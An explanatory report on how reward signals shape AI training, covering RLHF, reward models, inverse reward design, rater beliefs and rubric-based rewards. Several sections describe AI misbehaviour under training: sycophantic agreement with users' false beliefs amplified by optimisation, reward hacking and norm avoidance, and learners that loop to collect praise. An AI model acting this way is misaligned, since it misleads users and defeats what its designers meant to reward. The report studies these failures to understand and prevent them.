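# Reward signals in AI training as judgements, errors and unintended pressures

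## How AI systems are trained with rewards, and three things a reward can be

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The score, called a *reward*, is a number that a person, a program or another AI model gives to an output or action during training. Higher rewards make similar behaviour more likely. Developers use rewards when they cannot write a formula for what they want but can recognise it, or can hire people who do. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were trained this way after learning to predict text.

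A reward can be a judgement, an error or part of an unintended pressure. It is a judgement if someone meant to approve the behaviour that scored well, and an error if someone gave the score by mistake. An unintended pressure arises when many scores, each reasonable on its own, together push the system toward behaviour nobody intended. The difference matters when a trained system has an unwanted habit, because correcting wrong scores will not help if none were wrong. This report uses the three categories to organise the evidence, and they do not come from the research literature.

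### How a score changes a system

Researchers call the system being trained a *policy* and treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In a language model, the policy gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, such as a user's question. The *base model* is the language model as it was before the training in question.

Training runs in a loop. The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, a person or program scores them, and an optimisation program adjusts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the adjustment to a product:

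change in weights ∝ (how good the output was) × (direction that makes the output more likely)

Training makes an output more likely when the first factor is positive and less likely when it is negative. In most versions, an output counts as good only if its reward is higher than some point of comparison. One common method subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 8. An answer that earned 3 is about 1.3 below the average of the other three, so training makes it less likely even though its reward is positive.

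One score usually covers a whole answer, and several common algorithms apply it equally to every token (a word or piece of a word). If an answer has a clear layout and one false sentence, a high score makes both more likely. Training can distinguish the two only by scoring other answers that have one without the other.

### Where the scores come from

Rewards commonly come from three sources. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to predict which outputs people or other judges prefer, and then supplies rewards based on its predictions. A *verifier* is a program that gives a reward by checking an output, for example against an answer key or software tests. A judge, often another language model, scores outputs using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

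Lambert reprints the instructions that researchers wrote for one such judge, originally to compare chatbots. Under these instructions, the judge should consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should not let an answer's length influence it. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides, describes a variant from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which people write a set of principles once, a model rates its own outputs against them, and those ratings are used to train it.

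Developers combine these sources. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in a long stage with verifiers and a later stage with both verifiers and reward models. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain, with its own reinforcement learning, then merge the specialists. Lambert counts nine specialists for the 2026 model Kimi K3. A habit in a finished system can therefore come from any of several sets of scores.

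### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented way to turn human opinion into reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, then train a policy using that model's scores as the reward. The people who compare or score outputs are called *raters*.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work for simulated robots and Atari video games. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious formula. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

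In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 in three steps and called the result InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. With these and other prompts, some 13,000 in all, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. The resulting model was the base model for what followed.
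2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs.
3. The policy then answered about 31,000 prompts for which no human labels existed. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This was strong evidence that the training method changes behaviour in the direction raters like. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these preferences were mostly those of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than any broader notion of human values.

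#### From comparisons to a number

A rater who prefers one answer to another has not given either of them a number. The usual bridge is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y to some prompt, and r(y′) for the score of a rival answer. Then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

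Only the differences between answers' scores matter in a reward model. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

To fit the reward model, the training program looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair it computes a loss, a penalty for poor prediction:

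loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

If a reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

This calculation leaves out much of what the rater thought. The record of a comparison usually shows which answer won, but not the reason, and often not the strength of the preference. Meta added a term for that strength when training Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 because the gains were diminishing. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) regard a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values, and the form of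 the data supports their view.

#### From a number to behaviour

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could drift into strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The aim of training becomes

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is computed by dividing the probability of each of the policy's answers under the policy by its probability under the base model, taking the logarithm of each ratio, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

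The number β stands for *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-reward outputs and away from its starting point. This notation follows *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Ouyang et al. and Lambert multiply the penalty by β instead, so in their formulas a larger β means less pressure.

This objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate:

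policy probability of y ∝ base probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

Suppose the base model gives one kind of answer 30% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, and the first kind scores higher by 1. With β = 1, the odds of the first kind grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its share rises from 30% to 54%. At higher pressure, a much smaller gap in score has the same effect, which is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common in training with verifiers, where many developers switch it off.

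### One score, three explanations

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for a sentence about the capital for a travel leaflet. One answer confirms this and includes a cheerful line about Sydney's harbour. The other corrects the capital to Canberra and includes a line about that city. The answer that confirms the mistake gets the higher score.

A reward could be an *intended judgement*, one that the person who gave or designed it would stand by, knowing the facts of the case. For example, a rater may know that the capital is Canberra but still reward a friendly leaflet that does not correct the user, because her instructions put helpfulness first and she thinks the user does not want a correction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer because it feels supportive, even when they do not share the user's belief. To test whether a reward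 was intended, we can show the person who gave it the facts and ask whether they would give the same score again. Other people may still think it a bad judgement, but they then disagree with the rater's aims or instructions, and checking her work for mistakes will not settle that disagreement.

The same score could be an *error*, a reward that is wrong by the standard its giver or designer was trying to apply. A rater who wanted to reward accuracy may believe that Sydney is the capital, a possibility that Shapira and colleagues also raise. Another may have clicked the wrong button. Identifying an error requires a statement of the intended standard and a way to establish the facts without relying on the rater. Both are easy to get for capital cities but much harder for a long legal argument or a judgement of tone.

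An *aggregate pressure* is a push towards some feature that arises from many rewards together and that nobody chose. A correction takes an extra sentence and can sound curt, so agreeing answers may tend to be shorter and warmer. Raters who like short, warm answers will pick them slightly more often, and could defend each choice. Suppose agreeing answers win 55 of every 100 comparisons with correcting ones. If the reward model gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another, the best fit puts agreement ahead by 0.2. With β = 5, this gap moves the policy as far as a gap of 1 did with β = 1, so a base model that agreed 30% of the time would now agree 54% of the time.

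Inspecting scores one at a time would not reveal this. The test is to check whether each score holds up on its own, and then whether the scores together favour something nobody meant to reward. The second check requires comparing averages, such as the mean rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, given the same prompts. Shapira and colleagues make that comparison in their study of *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. A difference in the averages does not identify its cause, because raters who share a misconception or who deliberately reward support would also produce one.

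### Where the kinds overlap

A single score can be of more than one kind. If many raters share a misconception, each makes an error, and their errors together create a pressure towards it. The rater who knowingly preferred the cheerful line about Sydney gave an intended judgement, but her score also adds slightly to a general pressure towards agreement, which she might dislike if she saw it.

The answer can also depend on whose standard applies. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who favoured the Sydney answer for its helpfulness could have followed the training instructions and still failed the evaluation standard. Her score would be the judgement she intended, but for designers who cared most about truth, it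 would reflect something close to an error in their instructions.

Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between sources of reward. When a verifier favours wrong answers, they call it a failure of specification, because a correct verifier would have separated right answers from wrong ones. When a reward model favours agreement, they attribute the bias to preferences in the data. That is a reasonable starting point, but a reward model can also be biased because it mispredicts the raters, in which case the bias doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

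The kind of reward can change from one stage to the next. The rater's choice about the leaflet was deliberate, but the reward model may learn from it and similar choices to score agreement highly in general. It may then give a high score to an answer that confirms a user's false belief about the dose of a medicine. Because no person gave that score, someone applying the tests has to ask the raters and designers what they would have said about the new case. The leaflet rater would probably be appalled, and by her standard the new score is an error, even though it came from a judgement she meant.

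The training algorithm handles all of these alike. The reward is a single number that scales the update to the weights, so a 3 given after careful thought moves the policy as far as a 3 entered by accident. Developers can allow for mistakes in advance. Christiano and colleagues, for example, fitted their reward model on the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps one surprising choice from counting too heavily, but the allowance is the same for every comparison and doesn't identify which ones were mistakes.

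## Reading a reward as evidence of what someone meant

A colleague who saw a rater's score might wonder what she meant by it and decide that she had made a mistake or had not thought of this case. Some researchers have designed learners that make a similar inference. These learners treat a reward as evidence about a person's goal, work out which goals would explain it, and then decide how to act.

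### What kind of statement a reward could be

If a reward is a message, it should be possible to put it into words. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, look for a way to do this in the branch of philosophy that studies norms of every kind, from morality to self-interest. A reward of 3 could be a verdict that the action was right, an evaluation that it was good to a certain degree, or a reason of a certain weight for doing it.

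Knoks and Slavkovik reject the idea that a reward is a verdict on whether an action is right or wrong. Rewards come in degrees and can be zero, but right and wrong have no degrees, and on the standard view every available action is one or the other. Whether an action is right also depends on more than the reward for that single step. For Knoks and Slavkovik, an action is right by the standard of a reward function if it belongs to the optimal policy, the way of behaving that earns the most reward overall. Buying a train ticket costs money, but it can still be right because it is part of the best way home.

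Evaluations and reasons fit better, but both have the same problem. An action usually has several good and bad points, while a reward function gives each option one number, as if it could be good in only one way. Knoks and Slavkovik describe someone choosing between a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. Reasons also differ in kind, as a promise differs from a harm, whereas numbers can always be added up. In the example of the travel leaflet, the answer that confirms Sydney as the capital is warm but false. The rater may have weighed the two to reach a score of 4, but nobody can tell from the score how much she added for warmth or took off for falsehood.

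Using a separate reward function for each value solves part of the problem. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks its values and maximises the highest-ranked one first. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single reward but object that the ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than another person's welfare.

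*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes a related limit in its discussion of the "reward hypothesis", the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a total of numerical rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that a standard reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One of these, completeness, requires the person to be able to rank any two outcomes, even if only as equal. Some philosophers think that people cannot always do this, because there may be no common measure for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

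Giving both the walk and the breakfast a reward of 5 does not solve this. If the two are exactly equal, any improvement to one, however small, should decide the choice, such as a free coffee with the breakfast. Someone who finds them incomparable may still be just as undecided. Raters face the same problem when one answer is kinder and the other more candid. They have to pick one, and if they split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same score. The data then look like indifference, even if the raters had no common scale for kindness and candour.

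Another of the five conditions excludes some attitudes to risk, such as a willingness to pay extra for certainty. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what a reward function excludes and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up rewards.

### How people use rewards when they teach

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used experiments to examine whether people intend their rewards as incentives or as messages. A teacher who gives a dog a biscuit may be offering an incentive, so that the dog acts to get more biscuits, or she may be telling the dog that it did the right thing.

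Participants taught a virtual dog to walk to a house without stepping in the garden. The dog moved on a grid of nine tiles, and the correct route was up twice, then right twice into the house. After each move, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to 1.

In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. The researchers looked for *positive reward cycles*, loops that bring a dog back to where it started with a net gain. Thirty-six participants created at least one. On one loop, the dog followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. On average, participants' responses to its six moves added up to a gain of 1.20.

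These cycles teach the wrong behaviour to a learner that sees feedback as something to collect. Suppose a teacher gives a dog praise worth 0.5 for each correct step along the path, a treat worth 1 for entering the house, and nothing for a step back. A dog that walks straight in collects 2.5. If the day lasts ten steps, a dog that paces back and forth three times before going in collects 4. If the day never ends, a dog that gives enough weight to later rewards does best by never going in.

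A learner that treats the same feedback as a message does not have this problem. Ho and colleagues model it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(target behaviour given the feedback) ∝ P(target behaviour) × P(feedback if that were the target)

The last term is the product of the probabilities of all the responses so far. Praise for a step up the path makes every target behaviour that includes that step more probable, but praise for repeating it only confirms what the learner already inferred, so the learner gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

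Teachers might begin with generous praise and withdraw it as the dog improves, which would remove the cycles. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog they had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. Participants lowered their rewards for the early steps, but those rewards were still above zero after seven days of perfect performance. By then the six-step loop earned an average of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

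In the last set of experiments, 540 people taught working learning algorithms, shown as dogs or as a small child. Some of the algorithms maximised feedback, and others interpreted it. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the interpreting learners learned to complete the task consistently. The maximising learners paced along the path collecting praise, and their teachers did not praise them less in response. The better an algorithm was at maximising feedback, the less well it tended to learn the task. Simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes could train every algorithm, so the task itself was not too hard.

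The praise in these experiments was an intended judgement, because the steps were correct. The incentive to pace was an aggregate pressure, which came from adding up the praise as if it were pay. The experiments in *Punishment* also support the communicative view. Participants expected a punishment that conveyed a message but imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

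This evidence has limits for AI training. Positive reward cycles need a task with several steps, and Ho and colleagues point out that the two accounts predict the same feedback when the learner makes a single choice. This applies to a chatbot that receives one score for a whole answer, but an AI system that earns rewards at several points in a long task is closer to the dog. The participants also gave feedback in different ways. In the first experiment, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. A learner that expected the first pattern and received the second could conclude that walking away from the house was correct.

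### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to reward functions that engineers write. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function covers only those. The robot then encounters lava. Because Alice never considered lava, her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

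They propose treating the reward function as an observation about what Alice wants, made in a particular context. They compare this with how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A robot can likewise infer what Alice wants from the reward function she wrote and the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

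The method has five steps.

1. The robot keeps a record of the training environment, the one for which Alice designed the reward.
2. It works out how a robot following the written reward would behave there.
3. For each goal that Alice might truly have, it calculates how well this behaviour would serve that goal.
4. It gives more probability to the goals that the behaviour serves well compared with what other written rewards would have achieved.
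5. It plans with all the goals that remain plausible, rather than with the written reward alone.

Step 3 rests on an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true goal:

P(written reward, given the true goal) ∝ e^(c × V)

V is the average value of that behaviour, measured by the true goal. In the paper, a goal is a list of weights on features such as the number of grass squares crossed, so V is the sum of each feature's average count times its true weight. The number c measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. At c = 0 she writes reward functions at random, and at a high c she nearly always finds the best one. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write c as β, which stands for optimisation pressure elsewhere in this report.)

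Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(true goal, given the written reward) ∝ P(true goal) × e^(c × V) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. Without Z, a goal under which all behaviour scores highly would look probable whatever she wrote.

Suppose Alice could write only two reward functions, one favouring dirt and one favouring grass. If she prefers dirt, the behaviour from the first is worth 2 to her and the behaviour from the second is worth 0. If she prefers grass, the values are reversed. With c = 1, someone who prefers dirt writes the first function with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, and someone who prefers grass writes it with probability 12%. If the robot initially gives the two preferences equal probability, it should be 88% sure that Alice prefers dirt after reading the first function.

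Two possible goals might both favour dirt but differ on lava, which is deadly under one and harmless under the other. The training environment contained no lava, so the robot's behaviour there has the same value under both goals, and Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward function. The function therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and its belief about lava doesn't change. A robot that read the function literally would instead take the missing penalty to mean that lava is safe.

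Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handle this uncertainty by having the robot sample plausible goals and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. If the weight on lava could equally well be −10, 0 or +10, the worst case is −10, so the robot goes around it. Averaging the goals would give lava a weight of 0, and the robot would ignore it, just as a literal reader would. This method needs a fixed zero point, because adding a constant to every value under one goal can change which goal looks worst. In their trials, the best zero point was the average behaviour from training.

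They tested the method on simulated maps. With simple indicators for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a test of reward hacking, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another, and the robot went to the target that registered on both. In a harder test, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

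The method needs a lot of computation, since finding Z means solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. One shortcut is to treat the behaviour from step 2 as if Alice had demonstrated it herself c times. The robot uses a larger c when it models Alice as a better designer.

Later work keeps the basic idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one goal. This should help more when the designer makes different mistakes in different environments than when she overlooks the same thing in all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows true goals that are not weighted sums, if the robot can do approximate Bayesian inference over them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still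 models the reward a designer supplies as an approximation of a true reward that the agent does not know.

### Any choice as evidence about a goal

People can show a robot what they want by writing a reward function, demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, pushing the robot away or switching it off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that the robot can interpret all of these acts in the same way. Each act is a choice, often an implicit one, and is evidence about the reward function the person has in mind.

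To infer what someone meant by an act, a learner needs to know what else the person could have done, what each option would have led to, and how reliably she picks the better one. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so she probably expected continuing to turn out worse than stopping. Someone who pushes a robot's arm to the left could have pushed it to the right or not touched it.

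The Bradley-Terry model fits this pattern too, since a rater's chance of choosing an answer rises with the exponential of its score, just as Alice's chance of writing a reward function does. Fitting a reward model therefore already treats comparisons as evidence. In the next stage of RLHF, however, the policy usually trains on one best estimate of each score, with no record of how many others would have fit the comparisons equally well. The penalty for moving away from the base model restrains the policy equally whether or not the raters' wishes are clear. Inverse reward design keeps the range of possible goals and is cautious only where those goals imply different rewards.

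### When the model of the person is wrong

These methods use a theory of how a person acts to infer her goal from what she does. If the theory is wrong, the inference is wrong too, and the error may not show in the data, because we can't tell from someone's choices alone which reflect what she wants and which are mistakes.

Even in the dirt and grass example, how sure the robot should be that Alice prefers dirt depends on c. If it assumes Alice is a less careful designer, with c = 0.5, it should be only 73% sure, although she wrote the same function.

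Although the method handles things a designer could not have known about, it can misread her oversights, and a systematic oversight does more damage than general carelessness. Suppose the training environment did contain lava, and Alice overlooked it. Her reward function then sends the robot through lava in the environment she designed it for. The robot assumes that she chose a function whose results she would like, so it takes the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. It becomes more confident of the wrong answer than if the training environment had contained no lava.

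Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designer error is simple, that it makes no allowance for systematic bias, and that they had not yet tested it on human designers. Their experiments also used only goals that were weighted sums of features, and the method can't work unless the robot's list of possible goals includes a reasonable approximation of the true one. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. They expect it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

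### What raters believe the system can do

A person comparing two clips of behaviour may be judging what she expects to happen next as well as what she saw. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with raters who have false beliefs about the environment. It assumes that they judge each clip by adding the reward in it to the value they expect after it ends. Under that assumption, an algorithm recovered the same goal from the choices of two people who wanted the same thing but had different beliefs about the environment.

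Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study raters' beliefs about the system being trained. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but not for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer a clip of the car taking the cliff road. If training then produces a car that takes that road but sometimes swerves, it may go over the edge.

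Their model of preference uses the same sigmoid function σ as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(α × (A₁ − A₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the total *advantages* of the actions in each clip. An action's advantage is how much more reward the system would receive on average after taking that action than after acting as it normally would in the same situation. This depends on how the system behaves afterwards, and in this model the rater assumes it will follow the policy she believes training will produce. The number α sets how consistently she chooses the clip with the higher total. Earlier models counted only the reward within each clip, or assumed that the system would act perfectly afterwards.

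In a small example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a second choice, which earns 10 if the system chooses well and loses 10 if it chooses badly. The risky action earns 10 for a system that always chooses well, but loses 4 on average for one that does so 30% of the time. Two raters with the same goal can therefore give opposite answers because they hold different beliefs about how well the system will choose, and both answers are right given those beliefs.

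#### How much a mistaken belief can cost

The best belief for a rater is not always that the system will be perfect. Dandekar and colleagues define it as the belief that leads, through her comparisons, to the best policy that training can achieve. They then bound the loss from any other belief:

J(actual beliefs) ≥ J(ideal beliefs) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the average total reward of the trained policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. δ is the largest gap between the rater's estimate of an action's long-term value and the estimate under the ideal belief. A gap of 2 can lower J by at most 20 when γ = 0.9 and by at most 200 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as distant rewards count for more.

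The proof covers a simple case in which raters compare single steps and always choose consistently, and the trained policy satisfies every preference. It also assumes that the values under the ideal belief equal those under the best trained policy, which the paper's definitions do not guarantee. Large language models are far from meeting these conditions, so the bound is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for estimating its size.

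Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid with a goal that added 200 to the reward and two cliffs that each subtracted 200. They made the system act at random some of the time, and generated comparisons from an artificial rater that assumed either the correct rate of random actions or a wrong one. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
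|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four true rates, though only narrowly at 30%. At a true rate of 10%, a rater who assumed perfection did better than one who knew the true rate.

#### Whether real raters are affected

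Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs change what people choose by asking participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both clips showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

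People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If each person from one group were paired with each person from the other, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one more often than the less cautious one, by 31 percentage points. People who had seen no video did not differ significantly from either group.

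The result comes from a heavily filtered sample. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks for attention and data quality, and the analysis used 46 per group. It counted only the answers people said they were extremely confident about. The study is therefore good evidence that beliefs about a system can affect comparisons, but weaker evidence of how much they do in ordinary data collection.

Raters of chatbots could be affected in a similar way. Suppose a rater compares a confident answer about a drug dose with one that tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If she thinks the model is usually right about doses, she may reward the confident answer and stand by that choice for as long as she believes this. If the model is often wrong, her reward is an error by her own standard. The answer she rewarded may still be entirely true, so checking it for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

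Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limitations, or collecting comparisons in rounds and showing raters the current version before each round. The first option works only if raters can understand what the limitations mean in practice, which may take technical knowledge. Researchers could also model raters' beliefs instead of trying to change them. Dandekar and colleagues cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that human irrationality can help a learner infer a goal if the learner models that irrationality correctly.

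## Rewards written as rules, rubrics and tests

A rater who thinks a system is reliable may reward a confident answer that she would reject if she knew the system's record, and her score doesn't show that belief. Developers avoid part of this problem by writing the standard down as a rule, a rubric or a software test, which other people can read and compare with the scores. But a reward given under a written standard may still not be a judgement its author intended, because she wrote it with certain cases in mind and training applies it to thousands she never saw.

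### The wish, the code and the behaviour

*Specification* is the task of conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, divide it into three levels, a distinction Ortega and Maini published in 2018. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. The *design specification* is the objective the designer builds into the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is what the system does in use.

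Suppose a designer wants a robot to move a mug within a time limit, without breaking the mug or anything else. She might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The formula has no term for the mug's condition, so a robot that cracks the mug can still earn a full score.

In practice, the gap between what designers want and what they code can be harder to spot. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the tool learned to favour résumés like those of past employees. Rudner and Toner recount that it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain" and that the engineers took several months to discover this.

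A system can also behave badly even when its design specification is correct. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation. Bad behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the written standard is at fault. To find out, someone has to check whether the behaviour scores highly under that standard.

### What contracts leave unwritten

Economists and lawyers have long studied the gap between what people want and what they write down. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party owes the other in every possible circumstance, but almost nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, adding terms takes effort, and some things that matter are hard to observe or check. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose because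 they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward specification is routine and largely unavoidable. If they are right, asking designers to be more careful will remove only some of the faults. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she could have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breakages will ignore the vase, because its training algorithm receives only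 the reward and none of the unwritten terms that the worker and her employer both understood.

Adding a rule about vases would help in some rooms but do harm in others. If the boxes held equipment for treating trauma patients, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust system must be able to consult norms outside its reward function, as the worker does. However, agents can learn to game norms much as they game rewards. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains agents under explicit norms that have exceptions and describes this behaviour as *norm avoidance*.

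A reward can also distort behaviour when everything in it is correct. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Such teachers may spend more time on test practice than anyone wants, because creative problem-solving is hard to measure and so goes unrewarded. A fixed salary can be better. The same problem arises with a self-driving car, because it is easier to reward arriving quickly than making room for other drivers. The designer could defend every reward for a quick arrival, but because the rewards reflect only what she could measure, together they may push the car towards inconsiderate driving.

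### From a principle to an update

A language model can read criteria written in ordinary words, and it has learned a good deal about unwritten norms from its training text. Anthropic used this ability in *constitutional AI*, its 2022 method in which a model replaces human raters and judges outputs against written principles. The model also uses these principles, the "constitution", to criticise and revise its own answers.

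Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that this works because the principles are mostly prohibitions. In Cheng's view, what makes an answer better depends on the user and the situation, whereas a factual error or a recipe for a weapon is wrong in any context, and a judge can check for each separately. A finite list of such wrongs could then come close to expressing what its writers meant. The argument is plausible for contradictions and wrongly named capital cities but weaker for harm, since the vase example shows that whether an act is forbidden can depend on the situation. Cheng offers no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

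Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a separate rubric for each prompt instead of one list for all of them. Developers turn to rubrics in fields such as medicine, where no answer key or software test can settle whether a long answer is good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical procedure, which can be followed from the principle to the change in the policy:

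1. Someone decides on a principle, for example that medical answers should be accurate, complete and safe.
2. A person or a model turns the principle into criteria for one prompt and gives each criterion a weight. Undesirable features get negative weights.
3. A judge model reads the answer and marks each criterion as present or absent.
4. A formula combines the marks and weights into a score between 0 and 1.
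5. The training algorithm compares the score with those of other answers to the same prompt and adjusts the policy.

The formula in step 4 is

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

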